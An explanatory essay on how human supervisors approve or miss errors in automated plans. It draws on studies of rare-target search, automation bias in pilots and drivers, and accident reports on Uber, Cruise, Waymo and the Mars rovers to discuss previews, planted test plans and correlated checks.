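### What rare errors teach a supervisor

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of targets people miss in laboratory searches can rise from 10 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent just because targets become rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Jeremy Wolfe's research group identified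 this effect in visual search, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards.

When targets are rare, the main change is that people need more evidence before they report one. The targets don't become harder to recognise. People also search less, and eye-movement studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that they look at fewer objects in each picture. A remote assistant who scans a camera picture for something the car has missed is doing a similar search, although approving plans isn't quite the same task.

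Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is bad, and that a supervisor refuses half of the bad plans and 1 per cent of the good ones. The share of her refusals that are right is

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.048

or about 5 per cent. She refuses about 20 good plans for every bad one she stops. The table shows what happens over 100,000 plans, 100 of them bad, if she becomes less willing to refuse. Her ability to tell good plans from bad is the same in every column (a d′ of 2.33).

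| | Refuses 1% of good plans | Refuses 0.1% | Refuses 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans stopped | 50 | 22 | 8 |
| Good plans refused | 999 | 100 | 10 |
| Refusals that are right | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| Correct decisions | 98.95% | 99.82% | 99.90% |

As the supervisor refuses fewer plans, she looks better on the last two rows, but the number of bad plans she stops falls from 50 to 8. If she hears after each refusal that the plan was fine, she learns that her suspicions are usually wrong. Some robotaxi companies also keep scores for handling time, which encourage her to refuse less.

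Caruso and colleagues describe a test by Song and Wolfe in which people watched for road hazards. When hazards were rare, people became reluctant to report them, but only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. A remote assistant who never hears how her decisions turned out may therefore be less prone to this reluctance, though she also can't learn from her mistakes.

Supervisors often get lopsided feedback. When they refuse a plan, everyone can see the delay, but people may never find out whether the plan was bad, because the machine doesn't carry it out.

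### Pilots who agreed to conflicting instructions

Pilots can also consent to bad proposals from cockpit automation. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two ways a proposal can be wrong. In a goal conflict, the instruction makes no sense; for example, it tells the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine but the automation does more, less or something other than the pilot expects.

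Olson and Sarter published an experiment on these conflicts in 2001. Thirty pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, and each descent contained a different conflict. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worse with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

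Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001) explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots used to scan all their instruments, but in highly automated cockpits they tend to check only the readings that would confirm what they expect. For example, some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions for a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. After confirming the new runway, the pilot may never check whether the restrictions are still there.

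A preview can reinforce this habit if it shows only the change the pilot asked for. It might help more if it also marked every change she didn't ask for, including deletions.

Time pressure makes the problem worse. According to Olson, people in a hurry use less information, give more weight to the sources they consider important, and tend to stick with one strategy. A hurried supervisor may therefore look mainly at the proposed path.

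Automating more of a task can also make the computer's errors harder to spot. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which a system automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the flight computer. Pilots with this system were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. They knew less about the aircraft's current state, and when it unexpectedly climbed, some started troubleshooting the autopilot. In the flight-planning experiment, airline pilots who received a complete route also seemed to examine it less closely than those who had to sketch their own.

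### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A supervisor can look straight at a problem and still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Each supervised a car that drove itself behind another car for half an hour without hitting anything. The car in front then swerved, revealing a stationary dummy car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

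The car braked by itself for 30 of the drivers. The other 76 had to steer or brake to avoid a collision. All 76 got reminders if they looked away from the road for too long, and most had also attended a class that explained which obstacles the car couldn't detect.

| Instructions and reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 |
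| Class, reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 |
| Class, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

In total, 21 drivers (28 per cent) crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. Seven of the nine who crashed in the last group were holding the wheel. The differences between the groups were not significant. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Many said they had expected the car to deal with it. One had been about to steer but thought the car would.

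The crash rate might be lower on a real road, since the participants had a safety driver in the car and some assumed that hitting the object wouldn't be dangerous. Still, the car had followed the road and kept its distance for half an hour, which gave the drivers good reason to think it was competent and apparently influenced some of them more than the class did.

The drivers had no display of the car's planned path. They could see the obstacle but misjudged what the car would do about it. A path display might have corrected drivers who expected the car to steer around the bag, by showing a line running straight through it. But they would have had only about three seconds to look at the line, understand it and take over, and Victor's team didn't test such a display.

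Looking at the display also takes attention away from the road. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a driving simulator. During automated driving, people looked for long periods at a tablet that showed upcoming events, such as roadworks, and a rating of how well the car perceived its surroundings. The simulated car was at level 3, but another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found that drivers at level 2 reacted later and had less time left before a collision than when driving manually.

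### When a quick approval is reasonable

Supervisors who approve plans quickly aren't necessarily careless. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is bad, and that checking a plan properly takes an extra 20 seconds and catches half of the bad ones. A supervisor then has to check 2,000 plans to stop one bad plan on average, which takes about 11 extra hours. If a later safeguard would have caught nine out of ten bad plans anyway, the supervisor spends about 111 extra hours for each bad plan stopped that the safeguard would have missed.

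Careful checking would be a poor use of time for a schedule of photographs, where a mistake might waste ten minutes, but it could be well worth the time for a car about to cross into oncoming traffic. Time spent on routine plans also leaves less for unusual ones, so a supervisor who checks everything equally carefully may not be the safest.

The argument for quick approval depends on whether the safeguard catches the mistakes the supervisor would catch. A robotaxi checks for obstacles again before it moves, so an assistant doesn't need to spend long on whether a pedestrian might step out while she answers. But in Austin the car's own checks didn't stop it from passing the school bus. An assistant should therefore spend most of her time on things the car can't check well, such as what a police officer's gesture means.

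The second safeguard may also be a person who relies on the first. If two people each miss half of the bad plans, independently of each other, a quarter get past both. But if each is less careful because the other is there, and misses 70 per cent, 49 per cent get past both, almost as many as the 50 per cent that one careful person would miss.

In a second experiment, Skitka's team had 144 students work either alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. But both students in each pair watched the same screen, only one pressed the buttons, and the other had multiplication problems to do. Separate checks might work better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases caught targets no more effectively than double screening, in which two people examine each image.

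Supervisors may also check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. But accountability doesn't give supervisors more time or a better view. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that a driver who has been supervising for a long time may need more time to regain awareness of the situation than an emergency allows.

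### Planting bad plans

Because real threats are rare, airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then tells the screener whether she spotted them. Screeners see threats more often as a result, and the airport can measure how many each one catches. A company could test its supervisors with bad plans in the same way, for example by occasionally showing a remote assistant a path that runs through a parked van.

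Suppose the company adds 20 bad plans to every 1,000 real ones. If the supervisor still refuses half of the bad plans and 1 per cent of the good ones, she will refuse about ten of each. Half of her refusals will then be right, up from 5 per cent, so she has a reason to keep looking. After planting 200 bad plans, the company could also estimate her catch rate to within about seven percentage points. It could not get a useful estimate from the 10,000 real plans alone, because only about ten of them would be bad.

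Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slowing people down and having two people search together, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that raised detection was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on accuracy between long stretches with few targets and no feedback. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that it changed people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to recognise one. For a supervisor, that would mean rejecting more bad plans but also more good ones.

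Breast screening finds cancer in three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and bad plans might be about as rare. Radiologists can practise on old cases with known answers without delaying a patient. A remote assistant could similarly practise on recorded requests during quiet periods, perhaps in a burst at the start of a shift. Mixing planted plans with live requests would be more realistic, but would take time away from waiting cars. The software would also have to prevent any car from carrying out a planted plan.

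The planted mistakes must resemble real ones. A supervisor who gets good at spotting planned paths that run through parked vans may be no better at noticing a cyclist the car failed to detect.

### Judging the scene before seeing the plan

A proposal may influence what a supervisor looks for, so she could say what she would do before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea, among others, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who swapped ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some versions made people decide before they saw the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. As a group, these designs made people less likely to follow bad advice than simply showing the advice with an explanation.

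The designs that reduced overreliance the most got the worst ratings from users. They also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't.

For the car behind the delivery truck, the assistant might mark her own path on the camera picture and only then see the car's proposal. A company might reserve this slower method for requests where a mistake could injure someone. Buçinca's participants were choosing ingredients rather than dealing with traffic, so the benefit may not carry over to an assistant who has only a few seconds to respond.

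Showing several plans is quicker than asking the supervisor to sketch one. It also makes a bad plan easier to reject, because the supervisor doesn't have to invent a replacement. Layton and colleagues suggested this approach for flight planning but didn't test it. If all the plans come from the same world model, they may share the same mistake, and a choice between three paths could give the false impression that all the possibilities have been considered.

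In a car, objecting to the planned path can take physical effort. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people supervise a simulated car that steered towards a motorcyclist in every automated drive. Drivers felt less in control when the steering resisted them, and more in control when it gently guided them the way they wanted to go. The researchers recommend making it effortless to intervene. Because the car failed on every drive, the study doesn't show whether easier intervention would help someone who has stopped expecting failures.

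### Training, reminders and time to think

Telling people to check has little effect. In Skitka's second experiment, some students were told that they must verify all of the aid's output, and some saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Neither made a significant difference. Training that explained the errors people tend to make with automated aids did help. Students who had it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the standard training. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training doesn't prevent automation bias is therefore right if "prevent" means eliminate, but training can reduce it. The training had no effect on how often students missed events that the aid failed to announce.

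Experiencing a failure may teach people more than hearing about one. In experiments with automated aids, a failure affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of correct advice. But the lesson may not last or carry over to other problems. The 16 drivers in the first row of Victor's table saw their car drift out of its lane 15 minutes before the rubbish bag appeared, and five still hit the bag.

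Gaze checks, like those UN Regulation 171 requires, make people watch the road. In Victor's tests, 11 of the 30 drivers without reminders looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one fell asleep. None of the 16 drivers in the first group with reminders looked away for that long. Gaze checks are worth having because a driver who isn't looking can't notice a problem, but they don't measure whether she realises that she needs to act.

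Extra time helps only if people use it. Olson's evidence on time pressure is a good reason to give pilots longer to check an instruction, and to let a remote assistant take longer without lowering her score. But slowing people down was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe's search experiments. Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which forced delays made people more willing to report rare targets, so it isn't settled whether delays help. A compulsory five-second wait may work best when the supervisor has a specific task to do during it, such as marking her own path.

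Companies can also send supervisors fewer requests. Suppose the software approves the 900 plans in every 1,000 that it is most confident about and sends a supervisor the other 100, which include 80 per cent of the bad plans. Bad plans then rise from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent of those she reviews. If she refuses good and bad plans at the same rates as before, 29 per cent of her refusals are right instead of 5 per cent, and she has ten times as long for each plan.

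If the software sends a supervisor only the plans it flags as doubtful, and these include four fifths of the bad plans, she never sees the remaining fifth. If she used to catch 50 per cent of all bad plans, she now has to catch 62.5 per cent of those she sees to stop as many as before. She might manage that, because she has more time for each plan. But this depends on the software identifying doubtful plans correctly, and it could be very confident about a path that looks clear only because it failed to detect a cyclist.

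## Errors that a preview cannot show

The remedies for careless approval work only if a careful supervisor could find the mistake. Sometimes she couldn't, because the preview repeats an error in the machine's world model. For example, if the machine fails to detect a cyclist, the preview will leave the cyclist out too.

### Two worlds with the same preview

The problem goes beyond missed cyclists, and the argument for it has four steps:

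1. The world is in some state w, which includes everything that affects the plan, such as the cyclist and the grip of the road.
2. The machine's sensors and software reduce w to a model state, m(w), which leaves most of w out.
3. The machine computes both the plan and the preview from m(w).
4. If a safe world and a dangerous one have the same model state, they also have the same plan and the same preview.

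A supervisor who sees only the preview can't tell these two worlds apart. Whatever rule she uses to approve or refuse the plan, even a random one, she will refuse it equally often in both worlds in the long run. In the terms of the approval experiments, H equals F for these plans, so her sensitivity (d′) is zero. Training might make her refuse more of the dangerous plans, but she would then refuse more of the safe ones too. Adding randomness to the planner doesn't help either, because the previews then vary in the same way in both worlds.

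Information theory extends the argument to cases where the machine knows something about the danger, but not everything:

I(W; V) ≤ I(W; m(W))

W is the uncertain state of the world and V is the preview. Their mutual information, I(W; V), is the average amount by which seeing the preview reduces uncertainty about the world. This can't exceed the average reduction from knowing the whole model state. A sharper screen or a generated video may convey more of the model state but can't add facts about the world that the model state lacks.

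Suppose a car is approaching a stop line at 15 m/s. Its software always assumes a dry road and plans to brake at 4 m/s², which takes about 28 metres. The preview shows a path that ends at the line. But on one morning in ten the road is icy, and the car can brake at only 1 m/s². It then crosses the line at 13 m/s (47 km/h) and needs more than 110 metres in all to stop.

If the chance of ice is one in ten, a driver's uncertainty about whether the road is icy is 0.47 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The model state is the same on dry and icy mornings, so the preview does not reduce this uncertainty.

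Suppose the car now has a thermometer that reads below freezing on every icy morning and on a fifth of the others. A reading below freezing raises the chance of ice to 36 per cent, and a higher reading rules it out. On average, the thermometer removes 0.21 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the ice, so a preview can convey at most 0.21 bits about it. If the display draws the same line at every temperature, it still conveys nothing about the ice.

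### What the argument leaves open

The argument applies only to a supervisor who has nothing but the preview. A driver who scraped ice off her windscreen that morning has information the automated system lacks, as does a remote assistant who can see the raw camera picture or a factory operator who heard that someone had spilled oil by the loading bay. They can check the plan against that information, as JPL's planners did when they used ground-level images to change an AI-planned drive on Mars.

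The argument also includes no estimate of how often a machine cannot distinguish a safe world from a dangerous one. Some bad plans come from a good world model, and the preview may then show everything a supervisor needs to reject them.

Errors can therefore be sorted by what a supervisor would need in order to see them.

| Where the error is visible | Example behind the delivery truck | What the supervisor needs |
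|---|---|---|
| In the preview itself | The car plans to turn into the wrong street | Knowledge of the goal and the rules |
| Only beside independent evidence | The world model is missing the cyclist | A window or a raw camera picture |
| In neither | A child is standing behind the truck | A new measurement, or a more cautious plan |

An error can move to a different row if the display or the supervisor changes. Official reports on several accidents and recalls show how well the sorting works. In the road cases, no supervisor reviewed a preview beforehand, so any claim about what a preview would have shown is an inference from the reports.

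### Flood water and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to get through, slowed down and drove on. Its world model included the hazard, but its planner handled it badly. If a preview had drawn both the water and the path, a supervisor could have seen that the path entered the water and rejected the plan on that evidence alone. A display of only the path would have hidden the mistake.

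Errors involving closed freeway lanes are harder to classify. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both.

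If the software had recognised the zone, a preview could have shown the path entering it. If not, a supervisor would have needed a camera image showing the signs or cones. The same wrong turn can therefore belong in either of the table's first two rows, depending on whether the software recognised the zone.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with one operator on board to supervise it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the NTSB found from the car's data that the software never correctly predicted her path.

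| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
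| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Each time Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movement, including the evidence that she was crossing the road. The designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

A preview would have shown a clear path until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car planned to steer around her. By the formula for preview length given earlier, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs at least 3.9 seconds' warning to stop from the car's speed of about 20 metres a second. A display that also drew detected objects would have shown an object in the next lane whose label kept changing. That might have made an attentive operator look up, but the tablet in the car showed only the route and the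 car's movement.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The view through the windscreen was therefore independent evidence that could have revealed the error.

### The towed truck and the Cruise dragging

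In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, Waymo's software misjudged an object's movement for a different reason. A tow truck was pulling a pickup along the centre turn lane. The pickup faced backwards and stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo car coming from behind hit it. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the truck towing it persistently pointed in different directions. Neither Waymo's account nor NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the predicted motion. A preview could have outlined the pickup correctly and still shown a clear path for the car. If the display had also drawn the pickup's predicted path, a person who could see that the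 pickup was being towed might have noticed that the prediction made no sense. Noticing this would have required understanding the scene, because the software hadn't missed an object.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a vehicle struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet while moving to a side lane at up to 7.7 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

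Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked a pedestrian before another vehicle hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The software then lost track of her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the robotaxi kept moving instead of making an emergency stop because it failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position.

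A preview would have shown a short, empty path to the side of the road. Pulling over looks responsible after a collision, so a supervisor might have readily approved the plan. A live camera picture might have shown part of the woman, but a replay of the previous ten seconds would have been better evidence because it would have shown her disappearing in front of the car. A remote assistant who joins after a collision needs such a replay as much as the current view.

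### Soft sand and a hidden child

On 26 April 2005, Opportunity was nearly 40 metres into a planned 90-metre drive when its wheels began to slip in a wind-blown ripple of sand about 30 centimetres high. The wheels kept turning for roughly another 50 metres' worth of driving, but the rover made no progress. It stopped only when it detected that a turn at the end of the drive had gone wrong, according to JPL's *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights*. Freeing the rover from the ripple, which the team named Purgatory, took more than five weeks, according to JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005).

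An animation of the plan would have shown the rover rolling over the ripple, as it had rolled over many others. Photographs wouldn't have helped much either. In *A Mars Rover's Great Escape*, Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for the rovers' instruments, told David that "there was something different about this dune", which the team hadn't known beforehand. To cover long distances, the team had turned off many of the safeguards that detect slipping and sinking, and Squyres writes that this had worked well for several kilometres.

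Spirit's trap at Troy in 2009 was even better hidden. The rover's wheels broke through a thin crust into soft sand, on ground that project manager John Callas called a "perfectly camouflaged 'tiger trap'" in a JPL recording. The sand filled a shallow crater eight metres across (Arvidson and Bell, 2010, *Spirit Mars Rover Mission*). The crater was invisible to the eye but showed up in a height map once the team had removed the general slope of the ground (Lakdawalla, 2009, *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing*).

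The team built that map from photographs taken before Spirit got stuck, so some of the evidence was available in advance, though nobody had extracted it. But a shallow dip isn't a sign of soft sand, so a planner who had seen the map might still have driven on.

On a road, the hazard may be a person hidden from both the car and anyone watching through its cameras. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near a school in Santa Monica, California, and ran across the road between her car and the one in front. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Until she emerged from between the cars, both the preview and the camera picture would probably have shown an empty lane.

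A supervisor could still have asked whether 17 mph was too fast for that street. The limit was 25 mph, but it was school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 4.1 metres from 17 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph, excluding reaction time.

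A preview can show whether a plan allows for a hidden hazard, even though it can't show the hazard itself. It could display the car's speed past a row of stopped vehicles, or indicate that a 90-metre rover drive has no slip check. Opportunity's planners knew they had turned the safeguards off, and accepted the risk because similar drives had gone well before.

### Finding evidence that the model lacks

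The simplest remedy is to draw the path over the raw camera picture. This might have exposed the mistake at the closed ramps in Phoenix, since a person can read a closure sign that the software fails to recognise. But a camera can show less than a driver would see. In Tempe, the woman becomes visible in the recordings only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the video. The supervisor can also misread the picture, as did the assistant who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin.

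Uber's car had radar, lidar and cameras, so one type of sensor could detect what another missed. The radar detected the woman first. But all three fed the same tracking software, which discarded her tracking history whenever it changed her label, so the extra sensors didn't protect her from that fault. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after relabelling it.

Uber's modified Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which operated independently of Uber's software. Uber had arranged for both to switch off when its software was driving. The companies considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands.

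Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Still, the NTSB found that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made the system available during automated driving.

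A separately built simulator can find a bug in the planner or a command with unexpected effects, but if it starts from the car's own model state, the cyclist will be missing there too. It is more useful for rerunning the plan under different assumptions. The stop in the icy-road example needs a friction coefficient of at least 4/9.8, or 0.41, so the plan would fail in a simulation of ice. A display could warn the driver of this. The warning would appear on dry mornings too, so it wouldn't show whether there was ice, but a driver who had just scraped her windscreen would know to brake early.

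Machines can also compare their predictions with what happens next. After Purgatory, Opportunity stopped about every five metres to check for slip, one of its drivers told SpaceRef (2006). In October 2005, the rover measured 44.5 per cent slip after the first five metres of a planned 45-metre drive. This exceeded the 40 per cent limit, so it stopped, having risked five metres of wheel turns instead of 50.

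The same idea might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay where she was while she kept walking. But the software treated her as a new object each time it relabelled her, so it had no earlier prediction to compare with her movement. A separate monitor would have needed its own record of where she had been. The method also depends on a small surprise coming before the dangerous one, as when wheels start to slip. A child who runs out from between two cars gives no such warning.

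An alarm for unfamiliar conditions could go off before any prediction fails. For example, it could flag a pickup moving backwards at an angle, because few scenes in the training data look like that. It would probably not have gone off at Purgatory and Troy, where the ground looked familiar. An alarm that uses only the model state can also miss a strange object, since the software may already have labelled the object as something ordinary.

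Some of the most useful evidence comes from outside the vehicle, and it can help even when the car's sensors don't recognise a hazard. Waymo is using weather-based restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood while it develops a permanent fix for the flooding problem. It has also improved how it identifies planned freeway construction zones.

### When separate checks fail together

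A second check adds little if it fails in the same situations as the first. Suppose each of two checks misses 10 per cent of bad plans. If the misses are independent, 1 per cent of bad plans get past both. But suppose half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as training data that contains no towed pickups. Then 5 per cent of bad plans get past both checks for that reason alone, and chance overlap among the other misses brings the total to 5.3 per cent. A third check with the same weakness would reduce the total only to 5.0 per cent.

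The two Waymo cars in Phoenix were nearly identical, and both drove into the same pickup within minutes of each other, so using the second car's software to check the first car's plan would have been almost useless. A company that trains its planner and simulator on the same recordings may have a milder version of this problem, even if different teams wrote the two programs.

People can share a machine's assumptions. At Purgatory, a human reviewer could have approved the drive, an animation could have shown it going safely, and an alarm for unfamiliar ground could have failed to go off, all because the rover had crossed similar ripples safely. All three results would have rested on that one piece of evidence, so their agreement would have been less reassuring than it looked. A slip measurement provided separate evidence because it came from the ripple the rover was on.

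Overall accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a second check. A check that catches 60 per cent of all bad plans and half of those the existing check misses is more useful than one that catches 95 per cent of all bad plans but only 10 per cent of the missed ones. To estimate what share of the missed plans a new check would catch, a company could replay past failures, such as the Phoenix collisions, and count how many it catches.
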